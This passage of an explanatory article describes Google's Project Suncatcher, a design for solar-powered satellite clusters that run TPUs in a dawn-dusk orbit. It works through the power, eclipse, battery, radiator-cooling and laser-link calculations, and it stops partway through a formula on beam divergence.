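# Project Suncatcher: Google's design for AI data centers in orbit

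## What Google proposed and why

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project on running artificial intelligence (AI) in orbit. Google would put its own AI chips on solar-powered satellites, fly the satellites in tight groups, and join them by laser so that each group works as one computer. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) sets out the design and checks its main parts against physics, laboratory measurements and the likely price of rocket launches. Google released the paper on 4 November 2025, the day it announced the project.

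The paper is a feasibility study. It sets no date for a working system and doesn't specify a satellite's weight or how many chips it would carry. The main finding is modest. Travis Beals, who leads the project, wrote in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that the core concepts are "not precluded by fundamental physics or insurmountable economic barriers". Whether the system is worth building depends on its costs, and the paper states that its cost work falls short of a full economic analysis.

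### Authors and versions

The project came out of Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team that Blaise Agüera y Arcas co-founded. The team first had to win over the company's leadership. In *Google’s “Suncatcher” announced*, Stewart Smith (2025) recalls that Advanced Projects Group, the outside design studio he runs with Robert Gerard Pietrusko, built interactive visualizations for the internal pitch. The audience included Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its co-founder Sergey Brin.

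Nine people at Google wrote the paper. Agüera y Arcas conceived the project. Thomas Fischbacher worked out the orbits, Urs Köster and Rishiraj Pravahan irradiated the chips, Jessica Bloom analyzed launch costs, and Köster and Konstantin Gromov studied the laser links. Muon Space, a satellite company, provided a technical and economic analysis of the concept.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues posted the first version of the paper, 19 pages long, on the preprint archive arXiv on 22 November 2025. A revision in about June 2026 kept the argument but changed several figures. Two corrections count against the design, though neither overturns it. In the first version, a telescope 10 centimeters wide has room for several parallel laser beams once two satellites are within about 10 kilometers of each other; in the revision, that distance is about 5 kilometers. The researchers also first identified the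 memory stacks beside the processor as the part that stray particles disturb most easily. In the revision, they instead identify the processor's own circuits, where an error can pass without any warning.

### The case for computing in orbit

The case for Suncatcher starts with the large amount of electricity used by data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips that run AI. Their power use is often given in kilowatts (a thousand watts, about what a toaster draws) or gigawatts (a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor). Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect demand for power to keep growing even as AI becomes more efficient. For example, the energy used per query by Gemini, Google's family of AI models, fell 33-fold in a year, but use of AI products grew even faster, so data centers needed more energy. The researchers compare AI with electricity and the steam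 engine, whose uses kept spreading.

This is a premise rather than a forecast. The paper gives no figure for future demand, and its abstract begins with "if". Google's current spending fits the premise. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), Pichai said in May 2026 that demand for AI services exceeded supply. He expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year, more than six times the 2022 figure.

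The satellites would draw their power from the Sun, which radiates 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production. Hardly any of that passes near the Earth, so the amount one panel can collect matters more for a satellite than the total. Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives about 1.36 kilowatts, almost continuously in a suitable orbit. Over a year, a panel there receives up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground at middle latitudes, which loses light to night, cloud and a low Sun.

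Engineers have known of this advantage for decades. Isaac Asimov set his 1941 story "Reason" on a space station that beams power to planets, and in 1968 the Czech-born engineer Peter Glaser outlined such a system in the journal *Science*. Glaser chose geosynchronous orbit, according to the history of later American government studies in *Electricity from Space* (2016). At that height, 35,786 kilometers above the equator, a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and seldom enters its shadow. Solar panels would generate electricity, and a transmitter would beam it as microwaves to an antenna on the ground, where it would be converted back into electricity. MIT Technology Review's *Beam It Down* puts the arrays Glaser imagined at 50 square kilometers. In Discover, the physicist Harry Atwater says that such a system was "conceptually possible" at the time but that launching it would have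 cost too much.

Suncatcher puts the chips next to the solar panels that power them, so it sends only data to the ground instead of beaming down power. Data is much easier to send. Any energy a power beam loses on the way is electricity that can't be used, and the beam spreads so much over that distance that the antennas must be huge. A data link only has to deliver enough signal for a receiver to read, and satellites have done this routinely for decades with modest transmitters. A written question and its answer come to a few kilobytes. A data center also doesn't have to stay above one receiving antenna, so it can fly in a low orbit, which rockets reach more cheaply and from which signals arrive sooner.

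The American startup Starcloud, which published a white paper on data centers in space in 2024, reasoned similarly. Its founder, Philip Johnston, explained in a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that a data center in space can consume solar power close to its source and avoid transmission losses. His main reason for going to space is that energy projects on Earth are running into limits on where and how companies can build them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put less weight on this, but they count lower land and water use as a benefit.

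The other old obstacle, the cost of launch, remains. Rockets must now lift chips and cooling equipment as well as panels, while solar farms on the ground need no rockets. The case for orbit therefore depends on launches becoming far cheaper, and Google uses about $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s as its benchmark.

People at Google differ on how soon data centers in orbit could become practical. Pichai, the most optimistic, told Fox News in December 2025 that Google would soon begin building them, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to Quartz, he expects them to seem normal within about ten years. Beals is more cautious. He told NPR in October 2026 that he did not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper within five years, or to replace data centers on Earth any time soon. Semafor had earlier quoted him as saying of the project, "as with all the moonshots, there's no certainty".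 Google uses "moonshot" for long-range projects with uncertain outcomes, and *Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot to scale machine learning compute* (2025) places this one beside the company's self-driving cars and quantum computers.

### Chips, satellites and orbits

The design uses Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Google builds this chip for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The team tested the Trillium version, or v6e, which Google also uses in its data centers on Earth.

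An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts using data. Many chips share this work and must constantly exchange results, so a slow connection delays them all. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request, which a single chip or a small group can often do alone. Training therefore needs faster links between satellites than inference does. In Google's data centers, each TPU exchanges hundreds of gigabits per second with its neighbors over optical connections (a gigabit is a billion bits, or ones and zeros).

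A satellite consists of a payload (the equipment that does its job) and a bus (the body that provides power, steering and communications). In Suncatcher, the payload would be TPUs and the ordinary computers that manage them. Solar panels would supply electricity, radiators would shed heat, and small thrusters would correct the orbit.

The design assumes an altitude of 650 kilometers, within low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 kilometers. At that height, a satellite circles the Earth in roughly 98 minutes and can spend a third of each orbit in the planet's shadow. To avoid the shadow, Google would use a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night. The pull of the Earth's bulge at the equator turns the plane of this orbit once a year, so it keeps facing the Sun. The drawback is that signals take longer to reach some places on the ground.

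### From sunlight to an answer

Solar panels power the TPUs with little need for batteries. Nearly all the electricity the TPUs draw ends up as heat, and in a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away. Heat pipes therefore move the heat from the chips to radiators, which give it off to space as infrared light. Each pipe is a sealed tube in which a fluid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end.

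To send data between satellites, a transceiver turns the chip's electrical signals into laser light, and a small telescope aims the beam at a neighboring satellite, which turns the light back into signals for its own TPUs. In the paper's worked example, 81 satellites fly within a radius of one kilometer, with roughly 100 to 200 meters between neighbors. A control system with a machine-learning component keeps them close together and prevents collisions. The finished answer goes down to a ground station. Radio is enough for a pilot project, but a full-scale system would need lasers for this step too, which is harder than sending a beam between satellites because the light must pass through the atmosphere.

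Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the number of TPUs per satellite to later engineering and economic choices, though NPR reports that Google has dozens in mind.

Other designers, including Starcloud, have proposed single structures much larger than any rocket could lift in one piece. People or robots would have to assemble such a structure in orbit, its frame would add weight, and it would have trouble dodging debris. Google's team prefers many small satellites, which an operator can launch a few at a time. These satellites need extremely fast laser links and must fly very close together, requirements that a single structure would mostly avoid because most of its chips share one frame. The team also writes that the dawn-dusk band has room for terawatts of computing, but shows no calculation for it. One terawatt is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States.

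Later work has adopted the same layout. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) assigns heavy computing to "space data centers", which are satellites that fly in formation in dawn-dusk orbit. It adds separate constellations of free-flying satellites to handle users' traffic and lighter computing.

### What the study examines and what it leaves open

Google's researchers reason backward from a distant future in which most AI computing happens in space. Their intermediate goal is to show that a system in orbit could perform roughly as well as a data center on Earth, though they do not define the comparison further. The example cluster would be small by present standards. If each of its 81 satellites generated 28 kilowatts, the researchers' estimate for a recent model of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites, the cluster would have about 2.3 megawatts. Large new AI data centers on the ground draw hundreds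 of megawatts.

To judge whether the goal is within reach, the study takes up four questions:

1. Can lasers carry enough data between satellites? The target is about 10 terabits (10,000 gigabits) per second for each link, against 100 gigabits at most for commercial satellite lasers. The team calculated how much light the receivers need and sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench.
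2. Can dozens of satellites fly this close together without using much propellant? Here the team relied on orbital equations and computer simulation.
3. Do TPUs withstand the radiation in orbit? Köster and Pravahan ran a Trillium system in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis.
4. Will launches become cheap enough? Bloom extrapolated SpaceX's past prices and separately estimated costs from the published plans for its Starship rocket.

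The evidence for these answers varies in strength. The radiation test used the actual chip while it was running, and Google has since extended the test to space with a first satellite, in orbit since 1 October 2026 (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*). The laser result comes from a bench test, without the motion of two spacecraft. The formation has only been modeled, and the launch price is a projection about a decade ahead.

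Agüera y Arcas and colleagues sketch approaches to three other problems, ground communication, repair and cooling, but don't work out solutions. The best demonstration of a fast ground link they cite, NASA's TBIRD mission, reached 200 gigabits per second in 2023, a fiftieth of what they want from a single link between satellites. Technicians on Earth replace failed TPUs by hand, and the simplest alternative in orbit is to launch spare chips, which adds weight. For cooling, they specify heat pipes and radiators but don't give their size or mass. Beals told NPR that the radiators are among the heaviest components on the satellite now in orbit.

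## Electric power and cooling

The size of a Suncatcher satellite depends largely on its solar panels and on the radiators that release the panels' power as heat. The orbit makes the panels very productive. The radiators are harder to judge, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write little about them and most of the numbers come from outside engineers.

### An orbit that turns with the Sun

A dawn-dusk orbit avoids the Earth's shadow because its plane faces the Sun. The plane of an ordinary orbit keeps a nearly fixed orientation relative to the stars while the Earth travels around the Sun, so a plane that faced the Sun in March would be edge-on to it in June.

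The Earth's shape supplies the correction. The planet's radius is about 21 kilometers larger at the equator than at the poles, and the extra mass pulls a passing satellite slightly toward the plane of the equator. An orbit responds to this sideways pull as a spinning top does: it doesn't tip over, but its axis swings slowly around. The plane turns at a rate of

dΩ/dt = −(3/2) J₂ (R/a)² n cos i

Here Ω is the direction in which the satellite crosses the equator going north, J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's equatorial radius, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed, and i is the angle between the orbit and the equator. To follow the Sun, the orbital plane has to turn eastward 360 degrees a year, or just under one degree a day. At an altitude of 650 kilometers, an i of 98 degrees produces this rate without using propellant. The satellite passes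 8 degrees from the poles and moves slightly westward, against the Earth's rotation.

The 81 satellites in Google's example all fly in this plane. Seen from the Sun, they are side by side, so they don't shade one another's panels.

### Eclipses and batteries

The 8-degree lean that keeps the orbital plane turning also slightly misaligns it with the Sun. Over the year, the Sun moves 23.4 degrees north and south of the equator. At one solstice this partly cancels the lean, and the Sun is only 15 degrees off the orbit's axis. At the other, the two angles add up to 31 degrees. A satellite at 650 kilometers stays out of the Earth's shadow only while the Sun is within about 25 degrees of the axis, so every year has an eclipse season.

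Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), uses a standard approximation for the length of an eclipse:

t = (T/π) arccos[√(1 − (R/r)²) / cos β]

T is the time for one orbit, r is the orbit's radius, and β is the angle between the Sun and the orbital plane. At Suncatcher's altitude, the eclipse season lasts about three months, from early May to early August if the satellites cross the equator northward at dusk, or from early November to early February if they do so at dawn. Each satellite then enters Earth's shadow once per orbit, and at the solstice it stays there for just under 20 of the orbit's 98 minutes. Eclipses take up about 4% of the year. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids eclipses completely only above about 1,400 kilometers.

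At 650 kilometers, these interruptions occur around a solstice and add up to about two weeks a year. Some commentators have assumed shorter ones. Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, estimated that they occur at the equinoxes, last up to five minutes each, and total about two days a year.

A satellite that draws 28 kilowatts, the output Google estimates for a recent Starlink, would need a little over 9 kilowatt-hours during the longest eclipse. Its batteries have to hold more than that, because they age faster if fully drained and lose capacity over the years. With Turyshev's ranges for these effects, the batteries would weigh between about 50 and 290 kilograms. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a battery mass of 9.6 to 19.2 tonnes per megawatt for geostationary orbit, where the longest eclipse lasts 69 minutes.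 Scaled down to a 20-minute eclipse and 28 kilowatts, that is roughly 80 to 150 kilograms, on a satellite that weighs 575 kilograms in total.

In the worst weeks, the panels must produce over a quarter more power than the satellite consumes, because they also have to recharge the batteries. Panels that yield 28 kilowatts would therefore support only about 22 around the clock. Google could instead pause the chips while the satellite is in Earth's shadow, so that the batteries only have to run heaters, steering and communications. This would lose 4% of computing time over the year, and a fifth of computing time near the solstice. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues don't choose between the two options.

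The batteries would still go through far fewer cycles than in an orbit with an eclipse on every lap, about 1,300 a year compared with nearly 5,400. Near-continuous power reduces the need for batteries, as Beals wrote, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Is a panel in orbit eight times as productive?

A panel in orbit that faced the Sun all year without a break would receive about 11,900 kilowatt-hours per square meter, given sunlight of 1.361 kilowatts per square meter. Eclipses reduce this to about 11,450. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a database of solar measurements for their factor of "up to 8" but show no calculation. The factor is easy to check against typical values for sites on the ground.

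| Panel on the ground | Sunlight per year (kWh/m²) | Advantage of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, typical mid-latitude site | about 1,500 | 7.6 times |
| Fixed, sunny desert | about 2,400 | 4.8 times |
| Turning to follow the Sun, sunny desert | about 3,200 | 3.6 times |

The claim therefore holds for an average site in central Europe or the northern United States, for example. A company building a large solar farm for a data center would look for a better site. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an assessment by a research group that studies the consequences of AI, uses a figure of 3 to 5 times the solar output of a good site on Earth, which agrees with the two desert rows in the table.

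A yearly ratio also does not account for how long each panel works. The paper assumes that a satellite lasts five years, during which a square meter of panel would receive about 57,000 kilowatt-hours. A fixed panel in the desert receives slightly more over 25 years, a common service life for ground panels. Radiation also degrades panels in orbit, and Turyshev allows for a loss of 5 to 25% of their output by the end of a mission.

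No site on the ground can match the steadiness of solar power in orbit, where the longest gap in sunlight is 20 minutes. Forethought points out that a solar-powered data center on Earth needs large batteries and usually backup generators to run day and night. These must cover every night and long spells of cloud.

### What 105 square meters of panel can supply

Google's worked example borrows its dimensions from the Starlink v2 mini. SpaceX doesn't publish the panel area, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use an estimate of 105 square meters that rests partly on measurements of how brightly the satellite shines in the night sky. They assume that solar cells cover 90% of this area and turn 22% of the sunlight into electricity:

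105 m² × 0.90 × 0.22 × 1.361 kW/m² ≈ 28 kW

The efficiency is also an assumption. Gaalema, Indyk and Staley (2026) estimate in *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* that the silicon cells on the newer Starlink V3 convert 18% of sunlight to electricity. At that efficiency, the same area would yield about 23 kilowatts.

The chips receive less than the panels' full output because converting and distributing the power loses 5 to 12%, in Turyshev's ranges, and the panels age. Together these effects would reduce 28 kilowatts to between 19 and 26 by the end of the satellite's life, and the satellite's steering, communications and cooling would use some of what remains. In Turyshev's main example, each kilowatt delivered to the computers requires 5.64 square meters of new panel. At that ratio, the Starlink's 105 square meters would support about 19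 kilowatts of computing.

At 575 kilograms, the Starlink satellite weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of panel output, but about 31 per kilowatt that would be delivered to the chips. Turyshev expects 34 to 59 kilograms per delivered kilowatt for a computing satellite. Google's example is therefore light, which lowers the launch costs that the paper derives from it.

### Why cooling takes so much surface

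The vacuum of space insulates a spacecraft, much like the vacuum in the wall of a thermos flask, even though space is extremely cold. A spacecraft can shed heat by boiling a fluid and venting the vapor, but only until the fluid runs out. For continuous cooling, it must radiate its heat away. Every warm object emits electromagnetic waves, and at the temperatures electronics can tolerate, nearly all of this energy is infrared light with a wavelength around 10 micrometers.

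The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface radiates:

P = ε σ A T⁴

A is the area and T the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity ε is the fraction of a perfect emitter's radiation that the surface emits at the same temperature. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9.

A flat radiator with both faces exposed to space would need an area of 22 square meters to shed 28 kilowatts at 60°C, when each face emits about 630 watts per square meter. At 27°C, each face emits about 414 watts per square meter, so the radiator would need 34 square meters. The solar array is three to five times as large. Its panels shed the heat from unconverted sunlight from their own surfaces, so the radiator doesn't have to handle it.

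A real radiator also absorbs heat. At an altitude of 650 kilometers, infrared radiation from the Earth adds roughly 50 watts per square meter to a face that is edge-on to the planet, which raises the two areas to about 24 and 39 square meters. Sunlight can add far more. A white coating that absorbs a fifth of it would take in 270 watts per square meter when facing the Sun directly, two-thirds of what the same face emits at 27°C. Engineers therefore turn radiators edge-on to the Sun or put them in the shade. According to Turyshev, absorbed heat equal to 20% of the emitted heat increases the required area by 25%, and a share of 40% increases it by 67%.

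The satellite's panels, antennas and telescopes also block some of the radiator's view of space, a constraint that *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) stresses. Turyshev assumes that the radiator loses 10 to 30% of its ideal view. With all such allowances, the main example in his study needs 2.5 square meters of radiating surface per kilowatt of computing. At that rate, 28 kilowatts of computing needs 70 square meters, about the combined area of the two faces of the 34-square-meter radiator.

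In a dawn-dusk orbit, the Sun always shines from nearly the same side, so the backs of the solar panels stay dark. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests building the radiators there. A radiator emitting from one face at 27°C would need 68 square meters, and the example satellite has 105. But solar panels normally cool themselves through their backs, so with a radiator in the way, the cells run hotter and produce less power.

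### From the chip to the radiator

The heat starts in a chip a few centimeters across and has to leave through a radiator surface of many square meters. Gaalema and colleagues design for about 60 watts per square centimeter at the hot end, while their radiator emits less than 0.05, so the heat has to spread over an area more than a thousand times larger.

Heat from the chip first crosses the silicon and the chip's package. A layer of paste or soft metal, called the thermal interface material, fills the microscopic gaps between the package and a metal plate. A heat pipe carries the heat from the plate to the radiator. Inside the pipe, a porous lining called a wick draws the condensed liquid back to the hot end the way a paper towel soaks up water, so the pipe needs no pump. The heat then spreads sideways through the radiator panel and radiates into space.

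Heat flows through each step only if the temperature drops along the way. Turyshev writes the chip's temperature as the radiator's temperature plus the drops across the package, the cold plate, the fluid loop and the radiator panel. Because the chip's temperature has an upper limit, a smaller total drop allows a hotter radiator, which can be smaller.

Cooling is most constrained in the first few centimeters, where heat passes from the chip to the coolant. Gaalema and colleagues use figures for Nvidia's Rubin, a recent AI processor that draws 1,800 watts. With liquid at 45°C, it reaches an estimated 85 to 90°C inside, about 40 degrees hotter than the liquid. With liquid at 60°C, they estimate that it would reach 103 to 105°C, and the limit they quote is 105°C. Forethought uses a stricter limit of 83 to 85°C for modern chips but assumes a smaller difference of 15 to 25 degrees, so the practical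 maximum for the coolant is 40 to 60°C. Google gives no temperature limit for its Trillium chip. On either set of figures, a 60°C radiator has no margin, so the larger radiator areas, near 35 square meters, are the safer guide.

A hotter radiator can shed the same heat from a smaller area, but hotter chips use more power because their transistors leak more current and need a higher voltage. Gaalema and colleagues extrapolated from Rubin's published operating point and found that energy per token (a word or part of a word that a language model produces) rises by a third when the coolant goes from 35 to 60°C. The hotter radiator sheds 37% more heat per square meter, but the satellite has 34% more heat to shed for the same work, so it saves almost no radiator area and needs a third more solar panel. No experiment has confirmed the extrapolation, and part of the gain comes from a cooling system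 that keeps the chips very close to the radiator's temperature. Still, the result suggests that heat tolerance may not be an easy way to save weight.

The stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor can form a second hot spot. *Space-CIM* (2026), from Iowa State University, simulated graphics processors with this layout and found that limited radiator capacity caused severe hot spots in both the processor and the memory, which forced the processor to slow down. As a remedy, it examines a different kind of chip that does its arithmetic inside the memory and heats up more evenly. In a TPU, one overheated stack can slow the whole chip even when the average temperature is acceptable.

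Loop heat pipes, in which vapor and liquid travel through separate tubes, are a mature technology. JPL describes them as the leading passive system for moving heat on spacecraft, with hundreds of missions now using them. A 28-kilowatt satellite would need many of these sealed pipes in parallel, so if a speck of debris punctured one, the others would continue to work.

The alternative is to pump liquid around a loop, which makes it easier to carry heat over long distances. To carry 28 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 degrees, a pump must move about two-thirds of a kilogram per second. Pumps use power and can fail, and a leak can empty the loop. The chance that a radiator escapes all punctures falls exponentially with its area and its time in orbit, so Turyshev expects large radiators to need separate sections and valves. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital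 Data Centers* notes that making them repairable would add still more hardware, including redundant pumps and couplings that close when disconnected. Google prefers passive transport for reliability.

### The objection and the replies

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cover cooling in one sentence of their design overview and describe the remaining work in a short paragraph of the discussion. They call for better interface materials and better ways of moving heat to the radiators, and warn that satellites packed more densely than in their example might block one another's infrared emission. They leave the solution to later experiments in space. The Stefan-Boltzmann law supports their view that physics doesn't rule the system out, but it doesn't show whether a radiator light enough to launch can cool a TPU running at full power.

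Critics have focused on cooling. Brandon Lucia, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that more computing power in a satellite means "dumping more heat into the confined environment" inside it. Scientific American named the mass of large radiators as a drawback of orbital data centers in general. Google calls cooling "a crucial research challenge", and heat limits the chips on its first satellite to running for 15 minutes at a time.

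Some skeptics start with problems other than power and cooling. In Live Science's *'Putting the servers in orbit is a stupid idea'*, Joe Morgan of the data center company Patmos objects to the difficulty of repairs and the delay in sending data. In the same article, the engineer Paul Kostek counts cooling in space as an advantage because it uses no water.

Some supporters also claim large energy savings. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* cites a figure of 58% for cooling's share of a ground data center's energy use. Forethought puts the share at only 7 to 10% for Google and Meta, so radiators in orbit could save Google little electricity.

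The most detailed reply to the objection, from Forethought, concerns mass. The International Space Station's radiators, a 1990s design, shed about 13 watts per kilogram, and a satellite with radiators that heavy would be impractical. But the station's ammonia coolant leaves its radiators at about −40°C, and a panel at 20 to 40°C emits 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat per square meter. Forethought combines the higher temperature with thin carbon-fiber panels and estimates about 175 watts per kilogram for the complete system, with 360 as the upper end of its range.

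*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), from a group at the University of Pennsylvania, describes an even lighter design that hangs many small computing units on a long cable. Each unit sheds about 2 kilowatts of heat through a water-cooled radiator that measures 2 by 3 meters and weighs 5 kilograms, and its electronics run at about 80°C. The radiator's area is ample for that much heat, but its mass is very low, at less than 1 kilogram per square meter. Turyshev assumes 2 to 10 kilograms per square meter once supports and puncture protection are included.

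The spread becomes clear when each figure is applied to the 28-kilowatt example.

| Radiator | Heat shed per kilogram | Mass for 28 kW |
|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 13 W | about 2,150 kg |
| NASA carbon-composite prototype, scaled up by Forethought | 90 W | about 310 kg |
| Forethought, main estimate | 175 W | about 160 kg |
| Forethought, upper estimate | 360 W | about 80 kg |
| Tether design | 400 W | about 70 kg |

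Only the first of these has flown. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has built and tested the carbon-composite hardware on the ground, and the value in the table is Forethought's estimate for a full system based on it. The other rows are calculations. Even so, a satellite could carry enough radiator to cool AI chips, contrary to the simplest form of the objection. If Forethought's main estimate is about right, the radiator would be a heavy but ordinary part of the satellite, at roughly 8 to 13% of the mass in Forethought's own designs and a smaller share of the cost. Under the worst assumptions Forethought found, it would be 60% of the mass, and the only way to rule those assumptions out is to run hardware at full power in orbit for months.

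The timing of computing work is a lesser concern. *AI Infrastructure in Space* proposes that software schedule computing according to how much heat the radiators will be able to shed, and warns that a burst of work just before an eclipse may leave heat trapped in the satellite. This fits Suncatcher poorly, because in Earth's shadow the radiators continue to emit heat and no sunlight adds to the load. Cold is the greater danger during an eclipse. If the chips pause, the satellite cools quickly and then warms up again, about 1,300 times a year, and the repeated expansion and contraction strains joints and solder.

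### Solar cells, chips and radiator in one panel

A satellite with a separate radiator must gather electricity from a wide solar array, concentrate it in a small box of chips, and then spread the heat over a wide surface again. Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin propose distributing the chips across the array instead and using the back of the array as the radiator.

Each of their panels is 1.7 meters square, 6.4 millimeters thick, and supplies 1 kilowatt to its chips. Solar cells cover the front. Behind them is a 4-millimeter gap, empty except for a few insulating pillars, which keeps most of the cells' heat away from the electronics. The chips sit in a 7-by-20-centimeter module at the center, attached to a vapor chamber, a flat heat pipe in which water evaporates behind the chips, condenses all over the panel, and returns through a wick. The aluminum back of the chamber radiates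 the heat into space.

The large surface keeps everything cool. With the cells at 66°C, the radiator would run at 35°C and the chips at about 41°C, less than half the temperature that Rubin reaches in a data center on the ground. The main technical gain is that the chips would run only 5 to 7 degrees hotter than the radiator, an estimate based on a rough thermal analysis. The vapor chamber can spread heat over about a meter, which limits the panels to about 2 meters on a side.

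The panel weighs 3.1 kilograms per square meter. The radiator accounts for 2.4 of that, the solar cells for 0.5 and the electronics for 0.2. Since the radiator also supports the solar cells, the array needs no other frame. A kilowatt of computing takes about 9 kilograms of panel, so 28 kilowatts would take about 255 kilograms and 81 square meters, not counting the satellite's body. Separate radiators at 45 to 80°C would need 27 to 41% of the array's area, according to the same study, but they would also need their own structure and a system to carry heat to them.

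Gaalema and colleagues imagine a much larger satellite than Google does. About 16,000 panels would unroll into a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. The satellite would have 16 megawatts of computing power and a mass of 150 tonnes, and would launch on a single Starship. They assume custom development of every component. The solar cells, for example, would combine silicon with perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material, and still be 27% efficient at about 70°C.

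In the dawn-dusk orbit at 1,000 kilometers that Gaalema and colleagues chose, the satellite would pass through eclipses of up to 13 minutes, by the formula in Turyshev's study, although they describe the orbit as free of eclipses. The mass budget lists no batteries, and carrying the full load through the shadow would take 30 to 60 tonnes of them at the rates given for geostationary satellites. If the chips paused instead, a panel this thin would cool from 35°C to the freezing point of its water in about five minutes. The Pennsylvania tether design also needs continuous sunlight to keep its cooling water liquid. Either design could use a different fluid, keep some heat flowing, or fly above 1,400 kilometers to avoid eclipses, though the radiation is stronger there.

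Google has considered integrating the satellite's components but has not adopted this approach. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe their current design as relatively conventional, with a separate computer, satellite body, radiator and solar panel. They expect mass production to favor integration eventually, as it did in smartphones, where one chip replaced many. Lighter satellites will always be worthwhile because the cost of fuel sets a minimum launch price. The team mentions neural cellular automata, networks of identical cells that each exchange information only with their neighbors, as a possible basis for an integrated design.

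That choice would suit a panel with its chips spread far apart, because spreading them lengthens the connections between them. Gaalema and colleagues link each panel to each of its neighbors at 100 gigabytes per second and restrict their satellite to inference, because they think training requires tighter coordination than the panels could manage. Google wants its satellites to train models as well.

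## Laser links between the satellites

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want each link to carry 10 terabits per second, a hundred times the rate of Starlink's lasers, which work over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. In the announcement, Beals wrote that matching a data center on Earth would take "tens of terabits per second".

### How many chips a link can serve

A 10-terabit-per-second link could serve 25 TPUs if each sent the neighboring satellite 400 gigabits per second, which is in the range Google uses on the ground. It could serve 50 TPUs at 200 gigabits per second each, but only 12 at 800.

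But most of the traffic would stay within each satellite. Google connects Trillium chips in a grid, and each chip exchanges data directly only with the chips beside it. If a satellite carried 64 TPUs in eight rows of eight, only the eight along one edge would need to send data to a given neighboring satellite. At 400 gigabits per second each, they would use 3.2 terabits per second. The target therefore suits the dozens of TPUs per satellite that Google reportedly has in mind, provided that chips far apart in the cluster seldom need to exchange much data.

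### Many wavelengths in one beam

The first step toward 10 terabits is a technique from the fiber-optic industry called dense wavelength-division multiplexing. A single beam carries many wavelengths of light, each with its own stream of data, and the receiver separates them much as a prism separates colors.

Google would use transceivers already on sale for networks on Earth. Each sends 400 gigabits per second in infrared light, at a wavelength near 1.55 micrometers. It encodes four bits at a time by setting the strength and phase of the light wave to one of 16 states, and does this in two polarizations at once (light waves that vibrate at right angles to each other). Twenty-four such channels, spaced 100 gigahertz apart, would carry 9.6 terabits per second each way and fill half of the band that long-distance fiber normally uses. Spacing them 75 gigahertz apart would raise the total to 12.8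 terabits per second.

These transceivers need a lot of light. A receiver has to tell 16 states apart, which takes about 196 photons per bit, compared with about 71 for a laser that switches on and off. Each channel needs about 10 microwatts at the receiver, so 24 channels need about 240 microwatts, while long-range satellite links typically receive about 1 microwatt.

### How much light arrives

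The Friis formula gives the power that reaches a distant receiver:

P_R = P_T G_T G_R (λ/4πd)² L

P_T is the transmitted power, λ the wavelength, and d the distance. G_T and G_R measure how strongly the two telescopes concentrate light compared with devices that treat all directions alike, and L covers other losses. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues assume 5 watts of laser light, telescopes 10 centimeters wide with a gain of about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ each, and the loss of half the light along the way. For two satellites 5,000 kilometers apart, this gives

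5 W × (3.2 × 10¹⁰)² × (2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴)² × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 µW

At that distance, the beam has spread to a radius of at least 95 meters, and the receiving telescope catches about one three-millionth of the light. At 196 photons per bit, the 1.6 microwatts received can carry about 64 gigabits per second, which is in the range of today's commercial links.

The full 9.6 terabits needs 150 times as much light. Received power falls with the square of the distance, so the satellites must be about one-twelfth as far apart, or roughly 400 kilometers. The paper puts the limit at about 300 kilometers. That figure is consistent with the paper's first version, which assumed the receivers need 0.38 milliwatts.

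Neighboring satellites in Google's example cluster are more than a thousand times closer than this. Below about 4 kilometers, the formula no longer applies, because it gives a received power higher than the power transmitted. The beam hardly spreads over such a short path, so nearly all of it arrives. Five watts would be about 20,000 times what the receivers need, so the lasers could be far weaker. The telescopes could also be smaller, since a single beam needs an opening only about 2.5 centimeters wide to cross 300 meters.

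The satellites would fly 100 to 200 meters apart to shorten delays and make room for more beams. Google can't use links thousands of kilometers long because too little light would reach the receiver, but that limit doesn't explain such close spacing.

### Several beams through one telescope

The second step is to divide the telescope's opening among several parallel beams, each carrying its own 24 wavelengths. A narrow beam spreads faster than a wide one, so the distance determines how narrow each beam can be. For a beam that narrows to a waist halfway between the satellites and then widens again, the longest practical distance is

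L = πa²/λ

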